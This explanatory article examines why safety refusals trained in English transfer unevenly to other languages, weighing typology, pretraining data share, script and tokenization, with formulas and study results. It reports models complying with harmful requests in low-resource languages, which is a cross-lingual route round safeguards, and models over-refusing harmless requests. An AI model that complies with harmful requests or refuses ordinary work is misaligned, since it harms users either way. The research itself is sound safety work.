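# Why AI safety behaviour carries over to some languages and not others: typological distance versus pretraining data share

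## Safety training and its transfer between languages

Companies train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, and do most of this training in English. The refusals carry over to other languages, but unevenly. *All Languages Matter* (2023), an early test of four widely used models, found that English safety training had some effect in other languages, but the models still gave more unsafe answers in those languages than in English.

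Safety transfer is the degree to which safety behaviour trained in one language also appears in another. If a developer trains refusals in English and tests them in Swahili, English is the source language and Swahili is the target language. Researchers have offered four explanations for why safety behaviour transfers better to some target languages than to others: the language's distance from English in grammar and ancestry, the amount of pretraining text in the language, its writing system, and the number of word pieces it shares with English.

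### Pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather trillions of words, mostly from the web, and adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts this text well. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages. Google, Hugging Face and others have filtered its archive into training corpora.

English dominates pretraining data. It accounts for 4.12 trillion of the 6.11 trillion tokens used to train *MrBERT* (2026), an open family of multilingual text encoders. Irish accounts for 638 million, or one token for roughly every 6,500 in English. The share of other languages can be even smaller for chat models. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) reports that only a little over 5% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 (2024) were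 in languages other than English. For the trillion-parameter model in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), multilingual data made up 4% of the corpus, and half of that was in Romance languages.

Models read and write text in units called tokens. Before training, developers fix a vocabulary of tokens, and a program called a tokenizer splits all text into tokens from that vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token, while a word in a language that the vocabulary covers poorly may be split into many short ones. Llama 2 had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, compared with roughly 250,000 for traditional multilingual models, according to *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023).

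A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which each layer updates using information from the surrounding tokens. The lists at each layer are the model's internal representations. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, sometimes even across languages, so safety training in English can affect how the model behaves in Swahili. If a harmful request in Swahili has representations close to those of its English translation, the weights that make the model refuse the English request will also act on the Swahili one. The English training may have little effect if the representations are far apart.

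### Safety training

A pretrained model will continue a harmful text about as readily as any other text until developers train it further. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) defines safety alignment as post-training that aims to reduce harmful output. This definition excludes measures such as filtering harmful pages from the pretraining corpus.

Safety training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People, or another model, write good answers to sample prompts, including refusals of the harmful ones, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. Next comes preference tuning, in which the model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one, which for a harmful prompt is usually the refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score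 answers. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, while limiting how far it moves from its fine-tuned version.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a standard assumption about human choices: the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. They then used the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, and rearranged it to express the reward of an answer through the probabilities of the model itself, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, that term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly:

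$$\text{loss for one pair} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(g_w - g_l)}\right)$$

$g_w$ is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability the model in training gives the preferred answer to the prompt, divided by the probability given by a frozen copy from before preference tuning. $g_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the copy. The developer minimises the average loss over all the pairs. At the start the model and the copy are identical, so $g_w$ and $g_l$ are both 0 and each pair contributes a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as $g_w$ rises relative to $g_l$. Pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round get more weight, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

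Both $g_w$ and $g_l$ depend on a prompt from the preference data. If all the prompts are in English, the loss neither rewards refusals in Swahili nor penalises drift in the model's Swahili behaviour. Any change in that behaviour is a side effect of changing weights that the two languages share. The same is true of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

### Why most of it is in English

Preference data is expensive, and most of it is in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that most alignment methods were built for English and rely on large annotated datasets that most languages lack. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis et al., 2025), an earlier review of nearly 300 publications, found that the gap between English and other languages in safety research was growing.

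Collecting good annotations outside English is difficult as well as expensive. Annotators usually compare answers that a model has written, so a model that writes poor Hindi yields poor Hindi comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta addressed this problem by splitting off a copy of the model during pretraining and training it further on data that was 90% multilingual. Meta used this copy to collect better annotations in languages other than English while the main run continued. Even so, human annotations made up just 2.4% of Llama 3's multilingual supervised data, which was for fine-tuning in general and not only for safety.

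Research groups with smaller budgets usually translate existing safety data. *The Language Barrier* (2024) used translated versions of HH-RLHF, a preference dataset on helpful and harmless answers, for both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. *MPO* (2025) compared models across languages using English safety pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, translated with Google Translate.

### Measuring safety in two languages

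A fair test needs a set of harmful requests, which a model should decline, and a set of harmless ones, which it should answer. The most informative harmless requests look alarming, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines, reported separately for each set. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, although some studies count any response other than a refusal.

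Suppose a tester sends one model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in language A, and then the same requests in language B:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: refused | 85 | 90 |
| Harmful requests: harmful answer | 12 | 4 |
| Harmful requests: garbled or irrelevant answer | 3 | 6 |
| Harmless requests: refused | 2 | 80 |
| Harmful refusals minus harmless refusals | 83 | 10 |

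The model's refusals in B have little to do with harm, since it also refuses 80 of 100 ordinary questions there. Testing only harmful requests would hide this and make the model look safer in B than in A. A program that answered every message in B with an apology would be useless, yet it would have a refusal rate of 100% and an attack success rate of zero. The attack success rate also depends on how a study classifies garbled answers. Counting every non-refusal as a success gives 15% for A and 10% for B, while counting only harmful answers gives 12% and 4%.

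Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured how often models refused harmful and harmless requests. They subtracted the second rate from the first and called the difference selectivity. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, had a selectivity of 13.9 points in Swahili and 3.7 in Yoruba, even though it refused more harmful requests in Yoruba (43.5%) than in Swahili (22.9%). It also refused 39.8% of harmless requests in Yoruba, against 9.0% in Swahili. Google's Gemma-2-9B, tested on the same Swahili requests, refused 86.2% of the harmful ones and 1.0% of the harmless ones.

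Selectivity is still measured on a finished model, so it cannot show how much of the behaviour came from safety training. A model with weak Thai may do badly in Thai with or without safety training. To isolate the effect of the training, Yoon and colleagues compared four large open models, in English and five other languages, with copies whose refusal behaviour they had removed by editing the weights. The edited copies stood in for models that never had safety training. Safety gain was how many fewer unsafe answers the original gave than the edited copy. Safety cost was how often a judge model rated the edited copy's answer to a harmless request as more helpful than the original's.

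In most of the other languages, the safeguards reduced usefulness on harmless requests more than they did in English, and in many they also improved safety less. A small loss of usefulness did not prove that the safeguards were well calibrated. Qwen3-32B lost little in several languages because its safeguards were failing to engage there. Over-refusal accounted for only part of the loss. On two of the three sets of harmless requests, the originals refused hardly more often than the copies but still gave less useful answers, mainly because they left out practical detail.

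### Refusal, toxicity and classification

Most of this research measures refusal rates. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for treating safety as a yes-or-no refusal task, which misses conversations where a model accepts a user's dangerous premise. Other studies test whether a model writes less toxic text or can label text as harmful. There is no strong reason to expect all these behaviours to transfer between languages equally well.

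To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect the harm and then respond with a refusal, and transfer between languages can fail at either step. Refusal is also close to all-or-nothing, so a model may answer a request in full when its internal signal of harm is just below the level that triggers a refusal.

Toxicity tests usually give the model the opening of a text and score its continuation for insults, slurs or threats, rather than checking whether it refuses a request. PolygloToxicityPrompts, one of the benchmarks that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed, contains 425,000 naturally occurring prompts in 17 languages. Training that makes abusive words somewhat less likely improves the score gradually, so these tests detect partial transfer that a refusal test might miss.

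Guard models label a chat model's inputs or outputs as safe or harmful without answering the user. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 93.1% of harmful outputs in English but only 80.5% in other languages, where it also raised slightly fewer false alarms (3.3% against 4.0%). It cut violations by 86% in English, 77% in German, 51% in Thai and 48% in Italian when it filtered both the inputs and outputs of the largest Llama 3 model. These reductions are relative to each language's own starting rate, so they do not rank the languages by safety. Italian is much closer to English than Thai is, but its reduction was no larger.

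### Resource tiers

Most studies group languages into resource tiers, by the amount of text or tools available in each. Two schemes are common.

One uses a language's share of Common Crawl as a substitute for its share of the pretraining data, since developers seldom publish the real mixture. Aziz and colleagues put languages above 1% in the high tier, those from 0.1% to 1% in the medium tier and those below 0.1% in the low tier. Their 23 languages fall out as follows:

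- High: English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese.
- Medium: Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi and Persian.
- Low: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

Common Crawl says its language shares come from software that detects the main language of each HTML page and can identify 160 languages. Other counts give very different figures. English had 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026 in W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), but only about 20% of web pages in OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*. Developers also filter and reweight what they collect, so a Common Crawl share is only a rough guide to what a model was trained on. Aziz and colleagues call it a coarse proxy.

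The other scheme comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets each had in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, which they used as a measure of unlabelled text.

| Class | Languages | Speakers | Data available | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
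| 0 | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | 222 | 1.0 billion | Some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | 19 | 300 million | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Lao, Irish |
| 3 | 28 | 1.1 billion | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Dutch, Korean |
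| 5 | 7 | 2.5 billion | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese |

The schemes agree on low-resource languages such as Swahili and Amharic, which are class 2 and also in the low Common Crawl tier. They differ on mid-resource languages. Korean is in class 4 with Dutch and Russian, but its Common Crawl share puts it in the medium tier with Hebrew, a class 3 language. A study that reports refusal rates by tier can therefore get a different slope from the same measurements, depending on which scheme it uses.

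## Four explanations, how each is measured and why they are hard to separate

Resource tiers cover only one of the four explanations, the amount of pretraining text. To test it against the other three, a researcher needs a measure of each. Typological distance, script and subword overlap describe the source and target languages as a pair, while data share describes only the target. If a developer moved its safety training from English to Japanese, Icelandic's distance from the source language would change, but its share of the pretraining text would not.

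### Typological distance

Typology is the study of how languages differ in structure. A multilingual model may process similar constructions in different languages with the same weights. English and Icelandic both put the verb before its object, so the weights used to identify who does what to whom in an English request could also be used for an Icelandic one. Safety training that changed those weights would affect both languages. If this is the main mechanism, refusals should hold best in the languages structurally most like English, however little text in those languages the model was trained on.

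Researchers usually take their distances from URIEL, a database of facts about languages. Littell, Mortensen and colleagues (2017), in *URIEL and lang2vec*, introduced it together with lang2vec, a program that returns its contents as vectors, or lists of numbers. The syntax vector has 103 entries, each of them 1 if the language has a certain feature and 0 if it does not. Other vectors record sounds, family and location. The standard way to compare two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine distance:

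$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

When all entries are 0 or 1, $u \cdot v$ is the number of features the two languages share, and $\|u\|$ is the square root of the number of features the first language has. The distance is 0 for identical vectors and 1 for languages that share no features.

A small example can use three facts about word order: whether the subject comes before or after the verb, whether the object comes before or after the verb, and whether words like "in" come before or after their noun. This gives six possible features, and each language has three of them. Japanese shares only one with English, putting the subject before the verb, so its distance from English is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Tajik, a close relative of Persian, differs from English only in putting the object before the verb, so its distance is 0.33. Icelandic and Swahili share all three features with English,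 so their distance is 0.

The same formula also measures distance by ancestry. English belongs to the Indo-European family, its Germanic branch and the West Germanic sub-branch. Icelandic shares the first two but is North Germanic, so its distance is 0.33. Tajik is Indo-European and Iranian, which gives $1 - 1/(\sqrt{3}\sqrt{2})$, or 0.59. Japanese and Swahili come from other families and have a distance of 1. Swahili is therefore at the minimum distance from English on these word-order features but at the maximum by family. Its full syntax vector differs from that of English, but a study's choice of vector can still change which languages count as distant.

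URIEL also has large gaps. After merging their sources for syntax, Littell and colleagues had values for only 34% of language-feature combinations, and none for Slovak. They filled the gaps with guesses based on related, neighbouring and similar languages. These guesses were right 93% of the time when tested on known values. Syntactic distances that use them still partly measure language family and geography.

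Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*, tried to recompute the distances that URIEL supplies ready-made. The documentation gave two formulas, the cosine distance and an angular one:

$$d_{\text{angular}}(u,v) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}\right)$$

The angular formula reproduced 93% of the syntactic distances, and the cosine formula reproduced 24%. Both formulas rank languages in the same order but space them differently. For example, the cosine distance of 0.67 between English and Japanese becomes an angular distance of 0.78. Toossi and colleagues also found that URIEL gave a distance for every pair of languages, although it had no typological information for 31% of its 4,005 languages.

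Treating missing values as 0 gave the best match, but it can create distance where no difference is known. If URIEL had no entry for the position of the object in Icelandic, the word-order distance between Icelandic and English would rise from 0 to 0.18. Languages with little text are often poorly documented by linguists too, so a measure with this flaw partly reflects the effect of data share.

Some of the resulting distances are plainly wrong. URIEL put Croatian and Serbian 0.71 apart in syntax, further than English and French at 0.46. *URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) added five databases and recomputed their distance as 0.00 for Croatian and Serbian, but 87% of the values in the merged database were still missing. Coverage varies greatly by source. According to *A study of conceptual language similarity* (2023), the newer database Grambank lacks 24% of its values and the older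 World Atlas of Language Structures lacks 84%. *Modality Matching Matters* (2025) adds that many features are correlated, so one underlying trait can count several times.

### Pretraining data share

A model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful, and it learns a language mainly from text in that language. On this explanation, models should refuse harmful requests most reliably in languages with plentiful pretraining text, whatever their grammar or script.

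Studies usually take the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl because the shares differ so widely. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists shares for 30 languages, ranging from 41% for English to 0.0001% for Fijian and Dzongkha. An extra tenth of a percentage point would hardly matter for Japanese, but it would multiply the amount of Fijian text a thousandfold. On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase is a step of the same size. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) lists Japanese at 5.2018% of a 2025 crawl and Icelandic at 0.0415%, a ratio of 125, or about two steps.

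Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, used the logarithm of the share, $s$, to predict whether a model accepts a harmful request:

$$P(\text{accepts}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \log s)}}$$

A negative $\beta_1$ means the model accepts fewer harmful requests in languages with more text. If $\beta_1$ is 0, the share makes no difference.

A language's share of Common Crawl is only a proxy for its share of a model's actual pretraining mixture, so *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) checked an estimation method on bloomz-7b1 and EuroLLM-22B, whose language shares are public. Studies also use different cut-offs between resource tiers. Icelandic is low-resource under the 0.1% threshold that Aziz and colleagues use, but medium-resource in *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024),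 where the medium tier starts at 0.01%.

Developers also do more post-training in some languages than in others, which is a more serious problem for safety research. Burkert and colleagues placed Korean (0.84%) and Arabic (0.65%) in their top tier, above Czech (1.15%) and Indonesian (1.10%), because the major laboratories invest specifically in Korean and Arabic. If that investment includes examples of refusals, a model may refuse in Korean because its developer trained it to refuse in Korean. A correlation between data share and refusal would then partly reflect direct training rather than transfer from English.

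A language may also benefit from text in related languages. In *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, Swedish and Danish scored higher than their data share would predict, perhaps because text in English and other Germanic languages helped. If so, Icelandic has more useful text than its own share indicates, because the useful amount depends on typology as well as data share.

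### Script

Languages written in the same script share characters and often spell names, brands and loanwords the same way. This shared text helps a model connect the languages. English and Tajik lack this link because Tajik uses Cyrillic, and a computer stores the Latin letter "a" and the identical-looking Cyrillic letter as different characters. Refusals trained in English should therefore hold better in other languages that use the Latin alphabet.

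Script similarity is scored 1 if two languages share a script and 0 if they don't. This is easy to apply, but it treats Cyrillic and Japanese as equally different from Latin. It also cannot explain differences between languages that share a non-Latin script. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports that a Qwen model complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian and 92% in Tajik, both written in Cyrillic.

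### Subword overlap and fertility

A model stores one learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. If English and Icelandic text contain the same token, the model starts from the same vector in both, and safety training on English can alter how it responds to that token in Icelandic. Subword overlap measures how much the two languages have in common in this sense. The usual formula is the Jaccard index, where $A$ is the set of distinct tokens in a sample of one language and $B$ the set in a sample of the other:

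$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the English sample contains 20,000 distinct tokens, the Icelandic sample contains 12,000, and 8,000 of them occur in both. Together the samples contain 24,000 distinct tokens, so the overlap is 8,000/24,000, or 0.33. *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Philippy, Guo and Haddadan, 2023) describes this as a common method but lists others, including measures of how similarly matching words are spelled.

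Tokenizer fertility measures how finely a tokenizer cuts up a single language. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, define it as the number of tokens divided by the number of words:

$$F = \frac{T}{W}$$

High fertility (many tokens per word) could weaken refusals because the model has to assemble each word's meaning from fragments. But fertility can't be compared directly across languages, because words carry different amounts of meaning. The Swahili word *ninakupenda* means "I love you", so if a tokenizer splits it into four tokens, its fertility is 4 per Swahili word but 1.33 per English word. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, avoid this problem by dividing the token count by the number of words in the English original. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report values from 1.07 for Mandarin to 8.19 for Telugu.

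Overlap and fertility can vary independently, so a study that measures only one has not tested the other. Mandarin shares few tokens with English but has low fertility, because the vocabulary contains many whole Chinese words. A Latin-script language with little training text can have both high overlap and high fertility. The tokenizer splits its words into short pieces such as "ka" and "ni", many of which also occur in English but carry little meaning.

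### Representation alignment as an intermediate step

Any of the four factors could affect refusals by changing how close a model's internal representations are in the two languages. Representation alignment measures this closeness. A researcher runs $n$ sentences and their translations through the model and averages the cosine similarity of the resulting representations:

$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_i^{\text{source}} \cdot h_i^{\text{target}}}{\|h_i^{\text{source}}\|\,\|h_i^{\text{target}}\|}$$

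Here $h_i$ is the model's representation of sentence $i$. Unrelated sentences can also have similar representations, so a careful test involves subtracting the average similarity of mismatched pairs.

Alignment may be a step between a cause and its effect, so it should not be treated as a fifth explanation alongside the other four. Suppose more Swahili text brings a model's Swahili representations closer to its English ones, and this closeness makes its English refusals carry over to Swahili. A regression that includes both the amount of text and alignment may then show no effect of text, even though adding text would improve refusals, because it measures only the effect text has when alignment is held fixed. Fertility raises the same difficulty, because it depends partly on the amount of text.

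### English paired with four languages

The four explanations make different predictions for Icelandic, Japanese, Swahili and Tajik. The distances below are the ones calculated above from a few features. URIEL uses many more features, so its distances would differ.

| | Icelandic | Japanese | Swahili | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-order distance from English | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Family distance from English | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.59 |
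| Pretraining text | 0.04% of Common Crawl | 5.2% of Common Crawl | Below 0.1%; Joshi class 2 | Joshi class 1 |
| Script | Latin | Japanese (mixed) | Latin | Cyrillic |

If only one factor mattered, refusals trained in English should hold in this order:

| Factor | Expected order, best first |
|---|---|
| Word order | Icelandic and Swahili, then Tajik, then Japanese |
| Family | Icelandic, then Tajik, then Japanese and Swahili |
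| Data share | Japanese, then Icelandic and Swahili, then Tajik |
| Script | Icelandic and Swahili, then Japanese and Tajik |
| Subword overlap | Icelandic, then Swahili, then Japanese and Tajik |
| Fertility | Japanese, then the three languages with little text |

The orders for overlap and fertility are expectations from script, vocabulary and the amount of text, since the real values depend on the tokenizer.

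Icelandic and Japanese make the most useful comparison. Icelandic is close to English but has little pretraining text, while Japanese is distant from English but has a lot. Better refusals in Japanese would support data share or fertility as the explanation, and better refusals in Icelandic would support typology, script or overlap. The main complication is that a developer may have trained refusals in Japanese directly.

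Tajik is much less useful for separating the explanations. It has little text and a different script, so either could explain the high compliance rate Ivanova found. The low refusal rate that Aziz and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili shows that a Latin alphabet and English-like word order are not enough for safety behaviour to carry over. Either data share or family distance could explain that result.

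### Confounding

Two factors are confounded when they vary together, so that a study cannot tell which of them produces the effect. Most sets of test languages have this problem. The 23 languages that Aziz and colleagues tested can be sorted by family and script as well as by tier:

| Tier | Languages | Indo-European | Latin script | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 8 | 7 | 87.9% |
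| Medium | 7 | 3 | 0 | 78.9% |
| Low | 6 | 1 | 2 | 43.9% |

The refusal rates, averaged over three models, fall as the amount of pretraining text falls. But the proportion of Indo-European languages also falls, from 80% in the high tier to 43% in the medium tier and 17% in the low tier, so language family alone could seem to explain the trend. The only Indo-European language in the low tier is Sinhala, a distant relative of English, so there is no close relative there, such as Icelandic, to compare. Script fits the refusal rates less well, because the models refused far more often in the medium tier, where no language uses the Latin alphabet, than in the low tier, where two of the six do.

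Some of these links are causal. Developers usually build a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text. Languages with little text in the sample get fewer merges, so their words stay in fragments. Lundin and colleagues therefore note that their results cannot separate fertility from the availability of training data. Script also directly affects overlap, because two languages with different alphabets can share little beyond digits, punctuation and foreign names. The link between data share and distance from English is more of a historical accident, because many of the languages with the most text online are European.

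Confounding can also make studies contradict each other. Philippy and colleagues reviewed work on older multilingual models and found that some studies reported a benefit from shared vocabulary while others reported none. In two of the studies with no clear benefit, language pairs with little shared vocabulary usually also differed in word order. In another experiment, which varied the two factors separately in artificial versions of English, shared vocabulary mattered most when word order differed. The effect of one factor can therefore depend on the other, and an average over all languages would hide this.

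The explanations are easier to separate when the languages are well chosen. Kanepajs and colleagues tested the 24 official EU languages. Of these, 22 use the Latin alphabet and 20 are Indo-European, but their shares of Common Crawl range from about 41% for English to 0.0036% for Maltese. Script can therefore explain very little of the variation among them, which makes the set a better test of data share than a worldwide sample, but almost useless for studying the effect of script.

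### How many languages a test needs

Adding prompts does not solve the problem of confounding. With 1,000 requests in each of nine languages, a researcher knows the nine refusal rates precisely but still has only nine points with which to compare the explanations. To reach the usual 5% level of significance, a correlation $r$ across $n$ languages with $k$ other factors held constant has to exceed

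$$r_{\min} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + n - 2 - k}}$$

where $t$ comes from a standard table and is 2.36 for nine languages and no controls. This gives the following thresholds:

| Languages | No controls | One control | Two controls | Three controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 24 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

With nine languages, testing one explanation while controlling for the other three requires a correlation of at least 0.81 for significance, which is rare in this field. Balani and Panda's study of nine languages shows how much can depend on the significance threshold. Fertility had a correlation of 0.59 with the loss of a harmfulness signal in one model, which is not significant, and 0.72 in another, which is. For the first model, they also report a significant correlation of 0.695 between resource tier and this loss after controlling for translation quality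 (p = 0.038). That p-value doesn't account for the control, and correcting it gives about 0.056, just short of significance.

The thresholds understate the difficulty because the factors are correlated. If data share and typological distance have a correlation of 0.8 across the test languages, the uncertainty about each one's separate effect grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2}$, or 1.67. Those effects can then be estimated from 24 languages only about as precisely as from nine languages in which the two factors are uncorrelated. Related languages are also not fully independent observations, because a model that refuses reliably in Spanish will probably do so in Italian.

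Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, when they studied how much pretraining in one language helps another. Their model used 387 typological features of 24 languages, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the measured benefit. A second model, which used script, family, region and the amount of Wikipedia text, reached 0.62. Even with 552 language pairs, the difference was not statistically significant. The second model also included family, which many safety studies count as part of typological distance, so the comparison did not cleanly separate typology from other factors.

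Counting each answer as a separate observation can make a small sample look large. Kanepajs and colleagues fitted their main regression to 2,400 answers per model, 100 in each language. Answers in the same language share many features, including any systematic translation errors, so the regression can overstate the certainty of its results. As a check, they also fitted a simpler regression to the 24 acceptance rates, one per language.

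Choosing pairs of languages that differ mainly in one respect can achieve more than adding languages at random. Vaughan's figures point to several candidates:

| Factor to test | Pair | Roughly equal | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data share | Danish (0.44%) and Faroese (0.0045%) | Branch (North Germanic) and script | About 100 times more Danish text |
| Typology | Icelandic (0.042%) and Basque (0.031%) | Amount of text and script | Basque has no known relatives |
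| Script | Croatian (0.21%) and Serbian (0.21%) | Grammar and amount of text | Croatian uses Latin; Serbian uses Cyrillic and Latin |

A single pair of languages is weak evidence, because any two languages also differ in ways nobody has measured. The same result across several pairs would be hard to explain by confounding. Serbian allows the closest match, because a tester can write the same sentence in both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets.

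## What predicts the transfer of ordinary language skills

Researchers have studied transfer between languages for longer, and in far more languages, with ordinary skills such as labelling parts of speech or answering questions about a passage than with safety behaviour. Much as in tests of safety transfer, they usually train a multilingual model on a task in one language and then test it in others.

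### The dispute over shared vocabulary

Google pretrained multilingual BERT, an early text encoder, on Wikipedia articles in 104 languages. The training included no translations or other explicit links between languages, but when researchers then trained the model on a task in English, it could also do the task in other languages. One hypothesis was that word pieces common to many languages, such as numbers and names, led the model to represent the rest of those languages' vocabularies in a shared space.

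Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, tested whether transfer depends on the overlap between languages, which they measured with the Jaccard index. A BERT model pretrained only on English depended on overlap to recognise names, and it scored near zero in languages written in other scripts. But Multilingual BERT's transfer was largely independent of overlap.

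In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K and colleagues (2019) removed all character overlap between English and other languages. They shifted the code of every character in English Wikipedia by a large constant, producing a "Fake-English" that kept the grammar and word frequencies of English. Models pretrained on Fake-English and a second language still transferred between the two, only slightly less well than models pretrained with real English.

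Other studies did find a benefit from overlap, and the interaction with word order described earlier explains part of the disagreement. Philippy and colleagues add that overlap seems to matter more when the source language has a small pretraining corpus. They also suspect that differences in statistical method contributed to the disagreement. Two studies that used decision trees, which can fit curved relationships, found overlap most useful for grammatical tasks such as tagging. A third, which used linear regression, found the opposite.

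In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether sharing vocabulary between languages helps transfer in models that generate text. They trained bilingual models on six language pairs, each with four vocabularies that shared different sets of tokens. Models with any overlap transferred better than models with none, and shared tokens that meant the same in both languages helped most. However, K and colleagues had already shown that transfer is possible without overlap.

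### Script and the type of task

In *Match the Script, Adapt if Multilingual*, Fujinuma, Boyd-Graber and Kann (2022) found a larger role for script. They pretrained small models on English and up to nine other languages, trained them to tag parts of speech in English, and tested them on languages including 17 that were absent from pretraining. In a regression, accuracy was 6.1 points higher if one of the pretraining languages shared the target's script and 2.2 points higher if one shared its family. Syntactic similarity, calculated from lang2vec, had no detectable effect.

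This design tends to make script look like a strong predictor. A model that was never trained on Tamil script has untrained vectors for its Tamil tokens, so it can hardly do well in Tamil, whatever the grammar. Large chat models are pretrained on most major scripts, so script should matter less for them. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026), which covers models such as Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reports weak transfer between scripts on only one of its datasets.

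The best predictor of transfer depends on the task. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve, 2025) compared 263 languages. Syntactic similarity best predicted transfer in tagging and parsing sentences, while the number of shared three-character sequences best predicted it for a simple topic classifier that counted short character sequences.

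Blaschke and colleagues also built topic classifiers on multilingual BERT's representations. Their average accuracy on a new language depended on which of the two languages had been in BERT's pretraining data:

| Languages in the pretraining data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source and target | 68.3% |
| Target only | 46.5% |
| Source only | 36.1% |
| Neither | 33.2% |

Having the target language in the data made much more difference than having the source, which fits the data-share explanation.

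### A matrix of transfer scores

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured how much pretraining text in one language helps a model predict text in another. They pretrained one model on the target language alone for $d$ = 42 billion tokens. A second model got half its text from the target and half from the source, and they counted the tokens, $d_{\text{bi}}$, that it needed to predict the target language equally well. The transfer score is

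$$\text{score} = \frac{2d - d_{\text{bi}}}{d}$$

If the second model needs 84 billion tokens, it has been trained on 42 billion in the target language, the same amount as the first model. The source text has neither helped nor hurt, so the score is 0. The score is 0.5 if the second model needs only 63 billion tokens, and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

The full matrix covers 38 languages. Longpre and colleagues measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the others from training signals that took less compute to obtain. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, a larger gap than the one for language family. Both averages are negative, so most added languages hurt performance in the target language at this model size (2 billion parameters). English was among the five best sources for 19 of 30 targets, ahead of French (16), Spanish (13)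 and Hebrew (11). Transfer often differed by direction, and across all pairs the score in one direction was almost uncorrelated with the score in the other (−0.11).

In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) tested whether the script gap arose because the tokenizer had to divide 64,000 tokens among more than 400 languages. They pretrained 39 models on English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese alone, or on English paired with one of the others. They kept the vocabulary at 64,000 tokens but built it from 419, 20, five or two languages. Vocabularies built from fewer languages made English and German representations align earlier in the network, at layer 10 instead of layer 13, but transfer hardly changed. Every average was within half a percentage point of the overall mean. French still gained most from added English text, and Arabic and Chinese still lost.

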